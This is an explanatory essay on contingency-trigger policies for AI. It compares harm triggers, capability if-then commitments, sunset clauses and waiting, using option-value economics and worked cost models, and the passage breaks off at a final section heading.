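# Contingency triggers in AI policy: the option-value argument for rules that activate only if harm occurs

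## What a contingency trigger is and the argument for using one

A contingency trigger is a policy that a legislature, an agency or a company adopts in advance and that takes effect only if a stated condition is met. Tax and welfare law has long used such triggers. *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar 2019) lists US examples such as extra unemployment benefits that begin when a state's unemployment reaches a certain level, and farm subsidies that begin when crop prices fall far enough. More recently, economists, lawyers and AI researchers have proposed triggers for artificial intelligence (AI), a technology whose harms may turn out to be severe, mild or absent. Triggers are attractive because they seem not to hinder innovation if the harm never comes, whereas a rule that binds today hinders it to some degree either way.

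### A tax that rises with inequality

One of the clearest examples of a contingency trigger is a tax proposal that has little to do with AI. In *The Rising-Tide Tax System*, Burman, Rohaly and Shiller (2006) proposed that the United States index its income tax to inequality. In 2002, the richest 1% of US households received 13.4% of all income before tax and 11.4% after tax. Under one version of the proposal, Congress would pass a law now capping the top 1%'s share of after-tax income at 11.4%, and the tax authority would calculate the rates needed each year to keep their share within the cap.

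Every trigger, including this one, has four parts. The indicator is the quantity or event on which the policy depends, here the after-tax income share of the top 1%. The threshold is the value of the indicator at which the policy takes effect, here 11.4%. The response is what the policy then does, here making tax rates more progressive. The fourth part is a rule for switching off, here that rates ease by the same formula if inequality falls again.

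A rough calculation shows how strong the response could be. Suppose households outside the top 1% pay an average of 15% of their income in tax. The top 1% must then pay about 29% for their share of total income to fall from 13.4% before tax to 11.4% after it. If their share before tax rose to 20%, keeping their after-tax share at 11.4% would take a rate of about 56%. Burman and colleagues allow for a gentler version that offsets only part of the rise in the after-tax share, and offsetting half of it would take a rate of about 43%.

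Other proposals use different indicators, thresholds and responses. A plan by the law professors Ian Ayres and Aaron Edlin, reported in ABA Journal's *Law Profs*, used the ratio of the top 1%'s income to the median household income as its indicator. The threshold was 36, the ratio in 2006, up from 12.5 in 1980. The response can also come in a single step. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a bill, introduced by Senate Democrats in October 2026, that would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks, rather than the standard maximum of 26, once the unemployment rate reaches 8.5%.

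Kysar calls laws with contingency triggers "dynamic legislation" and requires that the law itself change in response to outside data, with no further act of Congress. A rise in the top tax rate that depends on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, qualifies. A tax deduction that depends on the taxpayer's own income does not, because the law stays the same while people's circumstances vary.

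### How triggers differ from other ways of regulating

Unconditional regulation takes effect on a set date whether or not harm has appeared. The date may be years away, as with US state bans on the sale of new petrol cars, but the rule is still unconditional because its start depends only on the date. Gould and Van Loo (2025), in *Legislating for the Future*, call such provisions "sunrise" clauses.

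A legislature could instead wait without a plan. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) argues that the best policy grows out of experience and that the urge to regulate new AI tools cuts that learning short. A trigger also leaves room for learning, but it has the legislature draft, bargain and vote before harm occurs rather than start once it sees harm.

Liability also comes after the event, but courts impose it case by case. Gabriel Weil has argued for strict liability for certain AI harms (the victim need not prove negligence), together with punitive damages and insurance requirements. Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, summarises the aim as making AI companies bear the risks that their products generate. Such a regime is in force from the first day and needs a defendant, whereas a rise in unemployment can activate a trigger even if no worker could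 prove which company's model replaced them.

A law with a sunset clause applies at once and lapses on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Inaction therefore ends the policy, whereas under a trigger it leaves the policy ready to take effect if harm occurs. Gould and Van Loo think sunsets suit a legislature that tends to pass too many laws, but they believe Congress passes too few to address future risks. Kysar adds that the expiry date is arbitrary, so a sunset may end a law that lawmakers still favour.

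For AI, the most important difference between triggers is how early they activate. A harm trigger activates after damage has occurred, while a capability trigger activates when an AI system can do something dangerous, before any damage. The best-known capability triggers are if-then commitments, which are pledges to have given safeguards in place if an AI model has a given capability. Holden Karnofsky explained them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends capability triggers for security policy, arguing that it is far worse for governments to be unprepared for a dangerous capability than to build tests too early. For labour and education policy, it recommends waiting for observable effects, because job losses and wage changes are measurable. This division is sensible provided that economic damage builds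 up slowly enough to be detected in the statistics.

### The argument and its premises

The case for a harm trigger over unconditional regulation comes down to five premises.

1. It is uncertain whether the harm will come.
2. An unconditional rule costs innovation in every case, whether the harm comes or not.
3. A trigger costs innovation only if the harm comes.
4. People will see the harm in time, and can then still stop it or compensate for it.
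5. The response will follow once the condition holds.

If all five premises are true, a trigger protects people as well as an unconditional rule would if the harm occurs, and avoids the rule's burden if it does not. Policymakers then don't need to estimate how likely the harm is, because the trigger is the better choice at any probability short of certainty. This is a large advantage when forecasts are poor, as they are in AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will have certain capabilities, and even good predictions of test scores would leave real-world effects highly uncertain. The report concludes that planning for several scenarios is essential. Option value is economists' term for the benefit of being able to choose later, with more information. If any premise holds only in part, though, the probability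 and size of the harm matter again.

The claim that a trigger reduces innovation only if the harm occurs also assumes that developers do not react in advance. A company that expects a heavy tax on automation once unemployment passes a certain level may invest less today, while unemployment is low. This change in behaviour before a policy takes effect is called an anticipation effect. It need not be bad, since the company might instead take more care to avoid the harm, but if it discourages useful work, the trigger reduces innovation from the day it is adopted.

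To see the harm in time, a government needs a reliable indicator and a harm that can be reversed, or at least made good with money. A reliable indicator has few missed alarms, where harm occurs but the trigger does not activate, and few false alarms, where the trigger activates although the harm it was meant for has not occurred. Irreversibility, the degree to which nobody can undo a harm or a policy's cost afterwards, varies enormously across the harms that people fear from AI. A government can replace a year of lost wages but can do little for people killed by a biological weapon, which is the main reason proposals about weapons use capability triggers. These triggers give more time to act but cause more false alarms, since a model may have a dangerous capability that nobody ever uses, and the developer still pays for the safeguards.

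The first three premises support plain waiting as much as they support a trigger, because waiting also imposes no burden if the harm never comes. A trigger's advantage is that the response comes sooner and more surely than a new law would. Gould and Van Loo's argument for this is that Congress tends not to pass laws against future risks, because such laws impose immediate costs on a few firms, which lobby hard, while the benefits are distant and spread over everyone. They concede that a badly designed trigger may produce too weak or too strong a response. They reply that a weak response is even more likely without a trigger, and that Congress is well placed to loosen a rule that proves too strict. But Congress could loosen a good rule just as easily.

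### Skladany's adaptive AI laws

*Adaptive AI Laws*, by Penn State law professor Martin Skladany, applies the idea to AI most broadly. Skladany argues that lawmakers may discourage discovery if they act too early, but if they wait too long, the harm may be well under way and a new set of billionaires may be ready to capture the regulators. He proposes passing laws now that contain different rules for different futures.

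Skladany proposes branching laws, modelled on the decision trees of machine learning, for AI's effects on society, where even the direction of change is uncertain. If job losses mount, one branch would introduce supplemental unemployment benefits, higher taxes on the rich or a universal wage. If employment grows, another would improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies. In schools, the law would restrict children's access to AI if it harms them as social media has, and provide public money for AI in education if it helps. Branches can divide further by use, so that the law tolerates fewer errors from medical AI than from AI in the arts, and fewer from a tool that helps diagnose patients than from one that suggests research ideas.

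For rules on the models themselves, Skladany assumes that AI will keep getting more powerful and so proposes sliding scales and hard triggers instead of the branches. For example, training data about human psychological weaknesses could teach a model to manipulate people. A sliding scale would ban more kinds of this data as models advance, while a hard trigger would ban all of it once models reach a predetermined benchmark. For catastrophic risks, Skladany also wants legislators to consider outright bans beyond a certain point, for instance on linking AI models to robots that synthesise new biological agents.

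The five-premise argument does not cover some of these proposals. Skladany would tie the energy that AI labs may use to how fast the economy switches to renewable sources. Such a limit adjusts with the pace of the switch, but it applies from the start, so it burdens labs even while the harm is absent.

One of the three benefits Skladany claims for adaptive laws is that lawmakers could act before problems grow, since larger problems involve more people and take more resources to solve. This benefit applies to laws that activate at an early sign of a problem. A law that activates only after job losses have mounted can soften them but can't prevent the losses that have already occurred.

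Another argument for triggers is that they would improve deliberation. Having to write a response for each possible future would push legislators to think those futures through, and would remove their excuse that nobody knows which one is coming. Kysar sees this work as the main drawback of such laws, because Congress must study in advance which conditions call for a change and what the change should be. Kysar argues that a legislature will tend to use sunset clauses when it has little information about the future, and that triggers become a real option when it knows more, whereas Skladany recommends triggers because so little is known. The two positions are partly compatible, since a legislature can write a response to mass unemployment without knowing whether unemployment will rise, as long as someone has thought of that harm in advance.

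The remaining benefit is legal stability, since AI labs would know beforehand how the law would change in each case. This is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that an inactive trigger imposes no burden. Labs benefit from knowing the future rules only if they plan around them, and a lab that plans around a future restriction is already reacting to it.

Skladany welcomes the if-then commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made but finds them insufficient. They do not cover every lab, carry no penalties, and let private companies decide how much safety is enough, a decision that Skladany thinks belongs to the public. In a Financial Times opinion piece, *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty*, Skladany adds that the pledges deal only with safety and leave out AI's wider effects on society. Skladany also writes there that government statistics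 on incomes, education and lifespans would serve as indicators for many laws. Mental health would be harder to measure and would need guidance from legislators and monitoring by agencies. Courts would settle disputes over whether a condition holds. Skladany cites state trigger laws on abortion, Medicaid and rent control as precedents. Neither text gives a figure for the job losses that would activate the unemployment branch, so it is impossible to tell how often or how soon it would activate.

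### Others who use the argument

People with different aims reason in similar ways. Free-market analysts want to avoid premature rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Value of Waiting* uses real options theory from finance to argue that holding off on AI bills has a value of its own. Ayres, Edlin and the economist Robert Shiller, in an article carried by the Gulf Times, want to share AI's gains. They present an automatic tax on high earners as "inequality insurance" that would complement regulation, as flood insurance complements a sea wall. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, a critique of the European Union's approach, Schrepel wants rules that can keep up with the technology, and includes "plural triggers" among the means.

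Researchers concerned with the largest risks from AI want governments to be ready. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal that Bullock defends, would have governments show restraint in the short term while building the capacity to regulate if that proves necessary. It differs from the free-market position in its fifth assumption, which is that institutional capacity takes a long time to build, so a government that waits for the uncertainty to resolve may have too little time left. It also differs from Skladany's plan by giving future officials information and legal powers and leaving the choice of response largely to them.

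A trigger can help such people agree on a policy. Gould and Van Loo note that members of Congress who disagree about what AI will do to employment may still agree on what should happen if unemployment passes a given level. Karnofsky makes the same point about dangerous capabilities. People who think these capabilities are imminent expect an if-then commitment to bring important safeguards soon, while people who think they are remote expect it to require little more than testing. Each side accepts the commitment because it expects its own forecast to come true. The threshold is harder to agree on, because a sceptic gives up little by accepting one that AI will never reach, and such a threshold is worthless to anyone who expects the harm.

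## How to calculate the value of keeping a policy in reserve

If the five premises hold only partly, choosing between a trigger and an unconditional rule requires a calculation. The method comes from environmental economics, where the original problem was whether to develop wild land.

### Where option value comes from

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied activities whose environmental costs are uncertain. Because a cleared forest cannot be brought back, leaving it standing for now keeps both choices open. If people may learn in the meantime what the forest is worth, waiting has a benefit that a comparison of average costs and benefits omits. Claude Henry developed the same idea in the same year. Environmental economists call this benefit quasi-option value because "option value" already had another meaning in their field, related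 to risk aversion.

The simplest statement of the idea is in Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Suppose the owner leaves the forest alone in the first period and chooses in the second between keeping it, with benefit K, and developing it, with benefit D. An owner who learns the true benefits before choosing will take the larger one each time. An owner who learns nothing has to take whichever is larger on average. With E standing for the expected value, the option value is the difference between the two:

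E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D])

This can never be negative, because an owner who learns something is free to ignore it.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives an example in which keeping a forest for good yields 320 if its genetic information proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Waiting and then developing it yields 140 in either case. If the two cases are equally likely, an owner who must decide in advance will keep the forest, for an average of 190. An owner who can wait and see will keep it in the good case and develop it in the bad one, for an average of 230. The option value is the difference, 40. Information has value only if it could change the decision, so if developing yielded only 50, the owner would keep the forest in either case and the option value would be zero.

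In *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck (1994) applied similar reasoning to companies. A hypothetical firm can spend 100 on a factory that will earn 180 if prices rise and 60 if they fall, with even odds. Expected earnings are 120, so the usual test favours building now, for an expected profit of 20. But if waiting costs nothing, the firm can wait and build only if prices rise. It then has an even chance of making a profit of 80, so its expected profit is 40. Building now gives up the option to wait, and Dixit and Pindyck argue that the firm should count that loss as part of the cost of the investment.

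Few people have measured how large option value is in practice. Among the attempts that the OECD reviews, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty about the value of Costa Rica's tropical forests justified conserving more of them, but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) found a much larger effect when they surveyed 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. The compensation respondents required for committing at once, instead of taking another year to learn more, was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

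### From forests to AI bills

Will Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, treats a regulator like Dixit and Pindyck's firm. The regulator can act now or hold its authority in reserve until it knows more, so an assessment of a new rule should count the flexibility that could be lost as well as the immediate costs and benefits. On this view, a widening gap between technology and law is often a reason to wait. Rinehart adds that AI would still be governed in the meantime, since the federal government already has more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other documents, as well as powers over consumer protection and product recalls. The calculation should therefore count against waiting only the harm that existing law fails to prevent.

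The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation, made a similar case in 2025 in comments to the White House's science and technology office. It recommended "strategic forbearance", or enforcing general laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while gathering evidence on whether AI needs its own rules. It argued that regulators who act early lose the chance to learn from the market and may lock in costs they cannot reverse.

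ICLE cites Arrow and Fisher in support, although they drew the opposite practical conclusion. They found that in certain important cases uncertainty lowers the net benefit of an activity with environmental costs, and that efficient policy will then generally restrict the activity somewhat. Arrow and Fisher treated the damaging activity as the irreversible step, but their theory favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, so ICLE can legitimately apply it to a rule it considers irreversible.

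The same ambiguity arises with climate change. As the OECD points out, money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but neither can the warming that builds up while governments wait be reversed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later, but he also warns that there may be irreversible harms on every side of a problem. The theory therefore can't settle whether to regulate AI now, because somebody still has to judge whether an AI rule would be harder to undo than the harm it is meant to prevent.

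Rules may be hard to undo. ICLE cites work by the policy analyst Adam Thierer on telecommunications rules that delayed digital networks and mobile phones in the 1980s and 1990s. *Radical Optionality* also warns that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. But ICLE asks Congress to attach a sunset clause or a mandatory review to every new AI regulation. If Congress can do that, new rules need not be permanent, and withholding them loses much of its option value.

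ICLE's main precedent is a 2004 US law on commercial spaceflight. By ICLE's account, the law barred the Federal Aviation Administration from issuing safety regulations for private human spaceflight until 2023, "unless a serious incident occurred". That exception makes the law a harm trigger, though ICLE presents it as forbearance. The indicator is a serious incident, and the response is that the agency regains its power to write rules but does not have to use it.

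The law also imposed some duties from the start. Operators had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and obtain their consent, and the agency could still enforce safety standards that protected the general public. Congress was experimenting mainly with the safety of people who had agreed to take part, whereas most of the people AI might harm will not have agreed to the risk. ICLE credits the law with helping to create today's space industry, but much of the growth it mentions, such as reusable rockets and lunar landers, has little to do with carrying tourists. There is also no comparable country that regulated early, so it is hard to tell how much holding back on regulation contributed.

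### A worked example

A small model lets us compare these policies. Suppose a new kind of AI system is dangerous with probability p = 0.2 and otherwise harmless, and nobody knows which. A dangerous system does harm H = 60 in each of two periods. A rule prevents all of the harm but sacrifices innovation worth c = 10 per period. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for AI. The example ignores discounting, so losses count equally in both periods.

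A permanent rule costs 2c = 20 whether or not the system is dangerous. Having no policy costs 2pH = 24 on average, so the permanent rule is slightly better.

Now consider a trigger that imposes the same rule in the second period if harm occurs in the first. Its expected cost is:

pH + p[qc + (1−q)H] + (1−p)fc + a

The first term is the harm in the first period, which the trigger does nothing to prevent. In the second period, a dangerous system activates the trigger with probability q, and society then pays for the rule. Otherwise the alarm is missed and society suffers the harm again. If the system is harmless, a false alarm still activates the rule with probability f. Last comes a, the cost of any anticipation effect. With the figures above, the total is:

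24 − 10q + 8f + a

A perfect trigger (q = 1, f = 0, a = 0) costs 14. The table also includes the reverse policy, a rule that applies at once and ends if research shows that the system is harmless.

| Policy | Cost if dangerous (20%) | Cost if harmless (80%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 120 | 0 | 24 |
| Permanent rule | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Perfect trigger | 70 | 0 | 14 |
| Rule first, lifted if harmless | 20 | 10 | 12 |

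The perfect trigger's expected cost is 6 lower than the permanent rule's, but if the system turns out to be dangerous, the trigger costs 70 and the permanent rule costs 20. Expected cost weights that outcome only by its probability. A government that particularly wants to avoid the worst case might reasonably choose the permanent rule despite its higher expected cost.

Economists have two measures of the value of flexibility here. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, shows how they differ, although Fisher treated them as equivalent. Quasi-option value is the value of learning to a government that has held back in the first period. Without learning, that government would suffer expected harm of 12 and then impose the rule at a cost of 10, for a total of 22. A perfect trigger lowers the total to 14, so learning is worth 8. Dixit and Pindyck's option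 value subtracts the net loss from holding back. In the first period, holding back means expected harm of 12 instead of the rule's cost of 10, a net loss of 2, which leaves the saving of 6.

### How bad a trigger can be before the permanent rule is better

Nobody can measure most of these quantities for AI with any confidence. It is easier to work out how far each one would have to move to change the ranking, which is called break-even analysis. For example, the permanent rule beats having no policy if pH is more than c, so with H at 60 and c at 10, a legislator need only decide whether the chance of danger is above one in six. *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper by Gibson and Tang (2025), considers break-even analysis among the methods for assessing AI rules whose costs and benefits are too uncertain for a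 standard cost-benefit analysis.

Applied to the trigger, the method gives a break-even point for each possible fault, on the assumption that everything else works perfectly.

- **Missed alarms.** The trigger's cost is 24 − 10q, which reaches 20 when q = 0.4. It could miss real harm three times in five and still match the permanent rule.
- **False alarms.** The cost is 14 + 8f, which reaches 20 when f = 0.75. False alarms are cheap here because each one costs only a single period of an unnecessary rule, whereas the permanent rule costs two.
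- **Anticipation.** The cost is 14 + a, so the break-even point is a = 6. This is over half of what the rule itself costs in a period.
- **Severity.** A perfect trigger costs pH + pc, or 0.2H + 2, which reaches 20 when H = 90. Above that, the permanent rule is better however well the trigger works, because the harm in the first period always gets through.
- **Harm that a late rule cannot stop.** Suppose that the rule, once activated, removes only a share r of the harm in the second period. The cost becomes 26 − 12r, so the break-even point is r = 0.5. If r is zero, the trigger costs 26 and is worse than no policy, because society suffers all of the harm and pays for a useless rule as well.

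With these numbers, a trigger can tolerate a large amount of any one fault, but several moderate faults together do more damage. A trigger that activates in 70% of the cases where it should and 20% of the cases where it shouldn't, and has an anticipation cost of 2, comes to 20.6, which is slightly worse than the permanent rule. With only one of these faults, it would have been clearly better than the permanent rule.

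The break-even point for severity matters most in the debate over catastrophic risk. If H were 600 instead of 60, a perfect trigger would cost 122 and the permanent rule would still cost 20. Rinehart writes that for existential risks, detection is more important than prevention. That could be right if regulators detect a dangerous capability before anyone uses it. Detecting the harm itself only increases q, which doesn't reduce the harm in the first period.

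First-period harm also means that a trigger can be the worse choice even when harm is not certain. A perfect trigger costs p(H + c), so with H at 60 it beats the permanent rule only while p is below 2/7, or about 29%. A trigger would be the better choice at any probability short of certainty if the government could respond at the first sign of harm, before much damage had occurred.

All of these figures depend on how quickly the trigger responds, because the example assumes that it activates exactly halfway through the period. If a perfect trigger activates after a share t of the period, its expected cost is 4 + 20t, which is 14 when t is a half, 9 when it is a quarter and 20 when it is four-fifths. An indicator that detects harm a quarter of the way through instead of halfway therefore lowers the expected cost by 5, almost as much as the trigger's whole advantage over the permanent rule.

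### Triggers and plain waiting

Rinehart and ICLE show that flexibility has value, but a trigger is only one way to get it. A legislature that waits and then passes a law if harm occurs is also flexible, and the same formula gives its expected cost if q is the chance that the legislature sees the harm and passes the rule by the start of the second period. Like a trigger, waiting has a lower expected cost than the permanent rule when q is more than 0.4 and nothing else goes wrong. If q is 0.5, the expected cost of waiting is 19.

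Waiting can also have a cost like *a*. Rinehart concedes that a regulator's option creates regulatory uncertainty for companies, which is why they often want a clear rule. A trigger might reduce this uncertainty, as Skladany expects, or it might add to companies' costs by making a heavy response more likely.

If the two approaches are otherwise equal, a trigger's advantage is 10 times the amount by which it increases q. Gould and Van Loo claim that Congress rarely legislates against future risks, which would mean that q is low for waiting. If q were 0.3 for waiting and 0.9 for a trigger, the trigger would save 10 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 6.

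The advantage of waiting is that the legislature can design the response after seeing the harm, and ICLE expects such rules to be more precise. A trigger's response is written beforehand, perhaps for a somewhat different problem. Suppose that a trigger has a 90% chance of activating when it should, but its response removes only 70% of the remaining harm. Its expected cost is 18.2. If a legislature has only a 60% chance of acting, but its law removes all of the remaining harm, the expected cost is about the same, at 18. The better choice depends on whether legislators are worse at passing laws in time or at predicting what the laws should contain.

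*Radical Optionality* combines the two. It includes if-then rules among several flexible tools, but it mainly recommends preparation that would make a timely and well-designed response more likely, whether or not anyone had written that response in advance. The main cost would be public money, and the essay argues that governments should spend almost without limit, even on measures with a 95% chance of being wasted. In the example, raising q by a tenth saves only 1 when H is 60 but almost 12 when H is 600, so the argument for such spending is stronger when H is larger. Governments that expect AI to be transformative therefore have a strong reason to prepare, but also more reason to doubt that a response after the harm will be enough.

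### Regulating first and lifting the rule later

Gibson and Tang describe AI regulation as an investment with several options, including those to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. Rinehart's argument uses the option to delay. The last policy in the table uses the option to abandon. The government imposes the rule at once, pays for research during the first period, and lifts the rule if the research shows no danger.

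This policy costs c in the first period and, if the system is dangerous, c again in the second. The total is c + pc = 12, which is 2 less than a perfect trigger. The two policies cost the same in the second period, because by then the government knows whether the system is dangerous and acts accordingly. They differ only in the first period, when the rule costs 10 and leaving people exposed costs 12. Regulating first is therefore cheaper whenever p is above one in six, which is also the threshold above which a permanent rule is better than no policy. If a rule is as easy to lift as to impose, and the government learns just as much whichever comes first, it should do whatever is best for the first period alone.

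The result holds only if people can learn whether a system is harmful without being exposed to the harm. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) finds that learning from real-world use generally favours faster adoption. Before release, a laboratory can test whether a model gives useful help with building a weapon, but it can't observe the model's effect on employment. If s is the chance that research clears a harmless system and the government then lifts the rule, the expected cost of regulating first is 20 − 8s. Regulating first then beats a perfect trigger only if s is above 0.75.

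The government must also be willing to lift the rule. Companies that have already paid to comply may want to keep it as a barrier to newcomers, and officials may fear being blamed if lifting it proves a mistake. A sunset clause like the one ICLE recommends would help, but the rule might then lapse even though the system is dangerous. If the rule always lapses when the system is harmless, and lapses with probability e when it is dangerous, the expected cost is 12 + 10e. The sunset clause therefore beats a perfect trigger only if the legislature would renew the rule for a dangerous system more than 80% of the time. Gibson and Tang favour caution in designing AI rules because the harm could be near-existential, but they also want governments to monitor developments and be willing to reopen their decisions.

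## How learning and irreversible harm change the answer

In the worked example, a rule stops costing anything once the government lifts it, and harm stops once the rule takes effect. In practice, both the costs and the harm can last longer. A company that has rebuilt its products to comply with a rule does not get the money back, and some damage continues whatever the government does later. Pindyck's *Optimal timing problems in environmental economics* models both problems together, with a policy that has sunk costs (ones nobody can recover) and environmental damage that is permanent. As in the climate example, sunk costs favour waiting and lasting damage favours acting early.

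The precautionary principle mainly concerns lasting damage. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) gave the principle an economic interpretation in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*. The cost-effectiveness condition allows sunk costs to be considered too, so the principle alone cannot settle whether irreversible damage or sunk costs matter more.

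A simple comparison can. Suppose a year of waiting would reveal whether an AI system is dangerous, and the chance that it is dangerous is p. Let S be the sunk cost of complying with a rule, and L the lasting damage that a dangerous system would do during the year without one. If the system is dangerous, companies will pay S sooner or later, so acting now wastes S only if the system is harmless. Acting now is therefore better when

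pL > (1−p)S

If p is 0.2, the lasting damage has to be more than four times the sunk cost. A harm trigger is a form of waiting, so the same test applies.

### When harm shows only in use

This comparison assumes that a year of waiting brings the answer. But some harms appear only when people use a technology, so a government that keeps it off the market learns nothing about them. Gans models this case over two periods. In each period, a planner acting for society chooses how widely to adopt AI, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). Full adoption brings a benefit b. With probability μ, AI is harmful, in which case full adoption also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner values the second period at δ times the first, where δ is below 1. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals the share of adoption in the first, so full adoption always reveals whether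 AI is harmful.

Suppose first that society can give AI up again. Full adoption is then worth

b − μd + δ(1−μ)b

The first two terms are the expected gain or loss in the first period. The last term is the benefit in the second, which society enjoys only if AI has proved harmless, since otherwise it stops using AI. The total is positive when

μ < (1+δ)b / (d + δb)

With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the cut-off is about 0.39. (The January 2024 draft of Gans's paper has a minus sign in the denominator, which would put the cut-off at 0.61, but the payoffs give a plus sign.) If society could learn nothing, it should adopt AI only when b is greater than μd, which here means μ below 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.39, AI has a negative expected payoff in the first period but is worth trying for what society would learn from using it.

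Now suppose that adoption is irreversible, so whoever adopts AI in the first period still has it in the second. Consider the last small group of users. Letting them adopt now brings an expected b − μd per unit. If AI turns out to be harmful, though, they will be stuck with a net loss of d − b in the second period, which they would have escaped by waiting. They should adopt now only if

b − μd > δμ(d − b), or μ < b / ((1+δ)d − δb)

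With the same numbers, the cut-off is about 0.15. Above it, the best choice is often partial adoption, which allows some learning while leaving fewer people stuck. The payoffs imply that society should start with about 69% adoption at μ = 0.2 and about 45% at μ = 0.27. Above roughly 0.29, it should not start.

The table gives the highest probability of harm at which full adoption is best, for several sizes of damage, with b = 1 and δ = 0.9.

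| Damage d | No learning | Learning, reversible | Learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 66% | 34% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 15% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 400 | 0.25% | 0.47% | 0.13% |

The reversible case corresponds to a harm trigger that withdraws the technology. If the damage is four times the benefit, this trigger beats a ban at any probability of harm up to 39%. If adoption is irreversible, the trigger can still stop further adoption, but it can't help anyone who has already adopted. At μ = 0.2, the best plan is worth 0.92 when society can withdraw the technology and 0.43 when it can't, so being able to withdraw it is worth about half of one period's benefit.

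Learning strengthens the case for a trigger less when the damage is very large. In this model, learning raises the acceptable probability by at most a factor of 1+δ, here 1.9, because full adoption exposes everybody to the damage before anyone learns of it. This limit is partly due to the model's short time horizon. If the knowledge stayed useful for ten later periods, each counting as much as the first, the reversible cut-off would rise to 79% for damage of 4 but would still be under 3% for damage of 400.

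In the version published in *Economic Policy* in 2025, Gans still concludes that the case for faster adoption is stronger when adoption is reversible. But in a 2024 commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans expects that some of AI's unintended consequences will be hard to undo, and recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. That advice fits the irreversible case, in which partial adoption is often best.

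Governments can also reduce d in advance. Gans suggests spending on social security, education and cybersecurity, and on an archive of time-stamped historical records that nobody could later falsify with AI. If such measures cut d from 4 to 3, the reversible cut-off would rise from 39% to 49%. They would also make learning less valuable, since society gains less from discovering a harm it can already soften. At μ = 0.2, the gain from being able to withdraw a harmful technology after full adoption, δμ(d − b), would fall from 0.54 to 0.36.

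### When time alone brings knowledge

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the opposite assumption, that society learns as time passes, however many people use the technology. In their model, a "disaster" means that the technology turns out to have many harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random date, after 20 years on average in their main example. Each year without one therefore makes society more confident that none is coming. If the chance of a disaster is 20% at the start, it falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40.

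The economy has many sectors, and each can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. A disaster does damage in every sector that uses the new technology, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. A sector should switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (value lost if the sector is stuck)

Here μ is the current chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that a sector cannot switch back. As μ falls and the new technology improves relative to the old one, more sectors pass this test, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption should therefore be gradual, and it typically speeds up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

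In their example, the damage in each sector is between one and five times its output, half of the affected sectors are stuck, the old technology grows by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. The best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. According to their formula, the faster-growing technology should come into use earlier, after about nine years instead of 18. But by year 40, only about 30% of sectors should be using it, compared with over three-quarters for the slower one.

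A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows with its capabilities, so a sector that can't stop using it suffers a loss that increases every year. At a discount rate of 4%, a loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year forever is worth about 71 today. If it grows by 3.8%, it is worth 500. The benefits grow too, but most of them lie far in the future, so a few years' delay gives up only a small part of them.

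This result holds only when the damage is larger than the technology's output. When the damage is smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth calls for faster adoption instead. The figure of almost 60 years also depends heavily on a growth rate just below the discount rate, which gives the distant future a lot of weight. The figure illustrates the mechanism but is a poor guide to how long AI should take to spread.

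The economics blog Marginal Revolution objected in 2023 that early, selective adoption can itself help people learn, and that rival nations may not wait. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might speed up learning, but add that it might also raise the risk. Gans adds "lab learning" to the two-period model, meaning that a laboratory can discover the harm without anyone adopting AI. If adoption is irreversible, the cut-off for full adoption falls from 25% with no laboratory to 19% if the laboratory detects half of all harms and 15% if it detects all of them, so better testing makes waiting more attractive. The next table gives Gans's results for how learning changes the best level of adoption in the first period.

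| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Harm shows only in use | Higher | Lower if AI looks worthwhile on average; higher or unchanged if it does not |
| A laboratory can find the harm | Unchanged | Lower if AI looks worthwhile on average; unchanged if it does not |

If Acemoglu and Lensman are right about learning, a harm trigger brings in regulation too late. They favour taxes on the use of the new technology, or a "regulatory sandbox" in which low-damage sectors choose freely whether to use it, while the others are barred from using it at first and the ban is lifted later.

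### Charging for harm afterwards

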